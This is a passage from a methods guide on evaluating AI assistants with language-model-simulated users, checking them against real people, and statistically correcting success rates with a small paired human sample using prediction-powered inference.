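2. Run every assistant on the same tasks with several models as the user, since changing only this model can move a success rate by nine points. Shuffle the order wherever a model compares assistants side by side.
3. Add a deliberately worse version of one assistant, and check that the simulated users' behavior and ratings change as people's do.
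4. Report the users' behavior, the task outcomes and the ratings separately, because a simulated user can be accurate on one and wrong on another.
5. Have people do a smaller set of the same tasks with the assistants that matter most. Include easy and hard tasks from each subject or type of document.
6. Report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same with people, and correct the success rates.

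Agreement between several simulated users makes it less likely that a result depends on one model, but it can't replace a test with real people, because the models may share faults. That test should also use different people from those whose conversations the developer used to improve the simulated user.

A hidden problem in step 2 is that a language model may simulate a different kind of student depending on how the tutor talks, whereas random assignment in an experiment with real students gives each tutor a similar mix of people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds evidence of such shifts and proposes checking for them by comparing something the assistant can't have affected. For example, if the simulated students report more years of schooling with one tutor than with the other, the test has compared two groups of students as well as two tutors. The paper also found that specifying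 such traits in the user profile substantially reduced the problem.

### Correcting a success rate with 50 people

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. The developer then draws 50 more tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one both with a simulated user and with a person. On these paired tasks, the assistant succeeds in 37 cases (74%) with simulated users and 31 (62%) with people. The simulation was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is:

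$$75 - (74 - 62) = 63\%$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the statistical basis for this correction, which survey researchers call the difference estimator. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same formula to simulated survey respondents. The correction works no matter how biased the simulated user is, as long as its bias on the paired tasks is typical of its bias on the other tasks.

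The developer could also ignore the simulation and report the 62%. The correction is worthwhile only if it gives a more precise estimate. Its 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{s_M^2}{N}}$$

Here $n$ is the 50 paired tasks and $N$ is the 1,000 simulated ones. $s_M^2$ is the variance of the simulated results, and $s_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the simulated and human results on the same task. The margin therefore depends mostly on how often the two results differ:

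| Paired tasks where the results differ | Corrected estimate | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 50 | 63% ± 10.9 | 62% ± 13.5 |
| 14 of 50 | 63% ± 14.5 | 62% ± 13.5 |
| 22 of 50 | 63% ± 18.3 | 62% ± 13.5 |

With these success rates, the simulated user's and the person's results would differ on about 22 tasks if the two were unrelated. The simulation improves the estimate only if the results differ on fewer than about 12. That may be hard to achieve in tutoring, where simulated students predict the outcomes of single lessons poorly.

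A tuned version avoids making the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a weight $\lambda$ for the simulated results, which in this example gives:

$$62 + \lambda(75 - 74)$$

The estimate uses the full correction when $\lambda = 1$ and only the human result when $\lambda = 0$. A well-chosen $\lambda$ makes the estimate at least as precise as the human result.

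The correction rests on several assumptions:

- **The paired tasks are typical.** If the developer picks mostly easy ones, the correction will be wrong for hard ones. *Lost in Simulation* found errors in opposite directions at different levels of difficulty. A developer who deliberately samples more hard tasks has to weight the results to match the full pool.
- **The participants are typical of the assistant's users.** A correction based on paid adults won't necessarily hold for schoolchildren, or for speakers of another dialect.
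- **The simulated user is independent of the human results.** Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that reusing training data makes the margins of error too small. Profiles taken from the same conversations would cause this problem.
- **The missing results are like the others.** If people who get frustrated leave and the developer drops their conversations, the estimate will be biased. Song and colleagues find that this also biases estimates based on people alone.

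Each assistant needs its own correction, because the simulated user may make different errors with different assistants. Comparing assistants also takes many more people. Suppose the simulated and human results differ on 8 tasks in 50 for each assistant. If the developer runs 10,000 simulated tasks per assistant, measuring the difference between two assistants to within 5 points would take about 475 human conversations per assistant with the full correction and about 720 without it. With 1,000 simulated tasks per assistant, the full correction would take about 1,050, so the developer would do better to use the human results alone.
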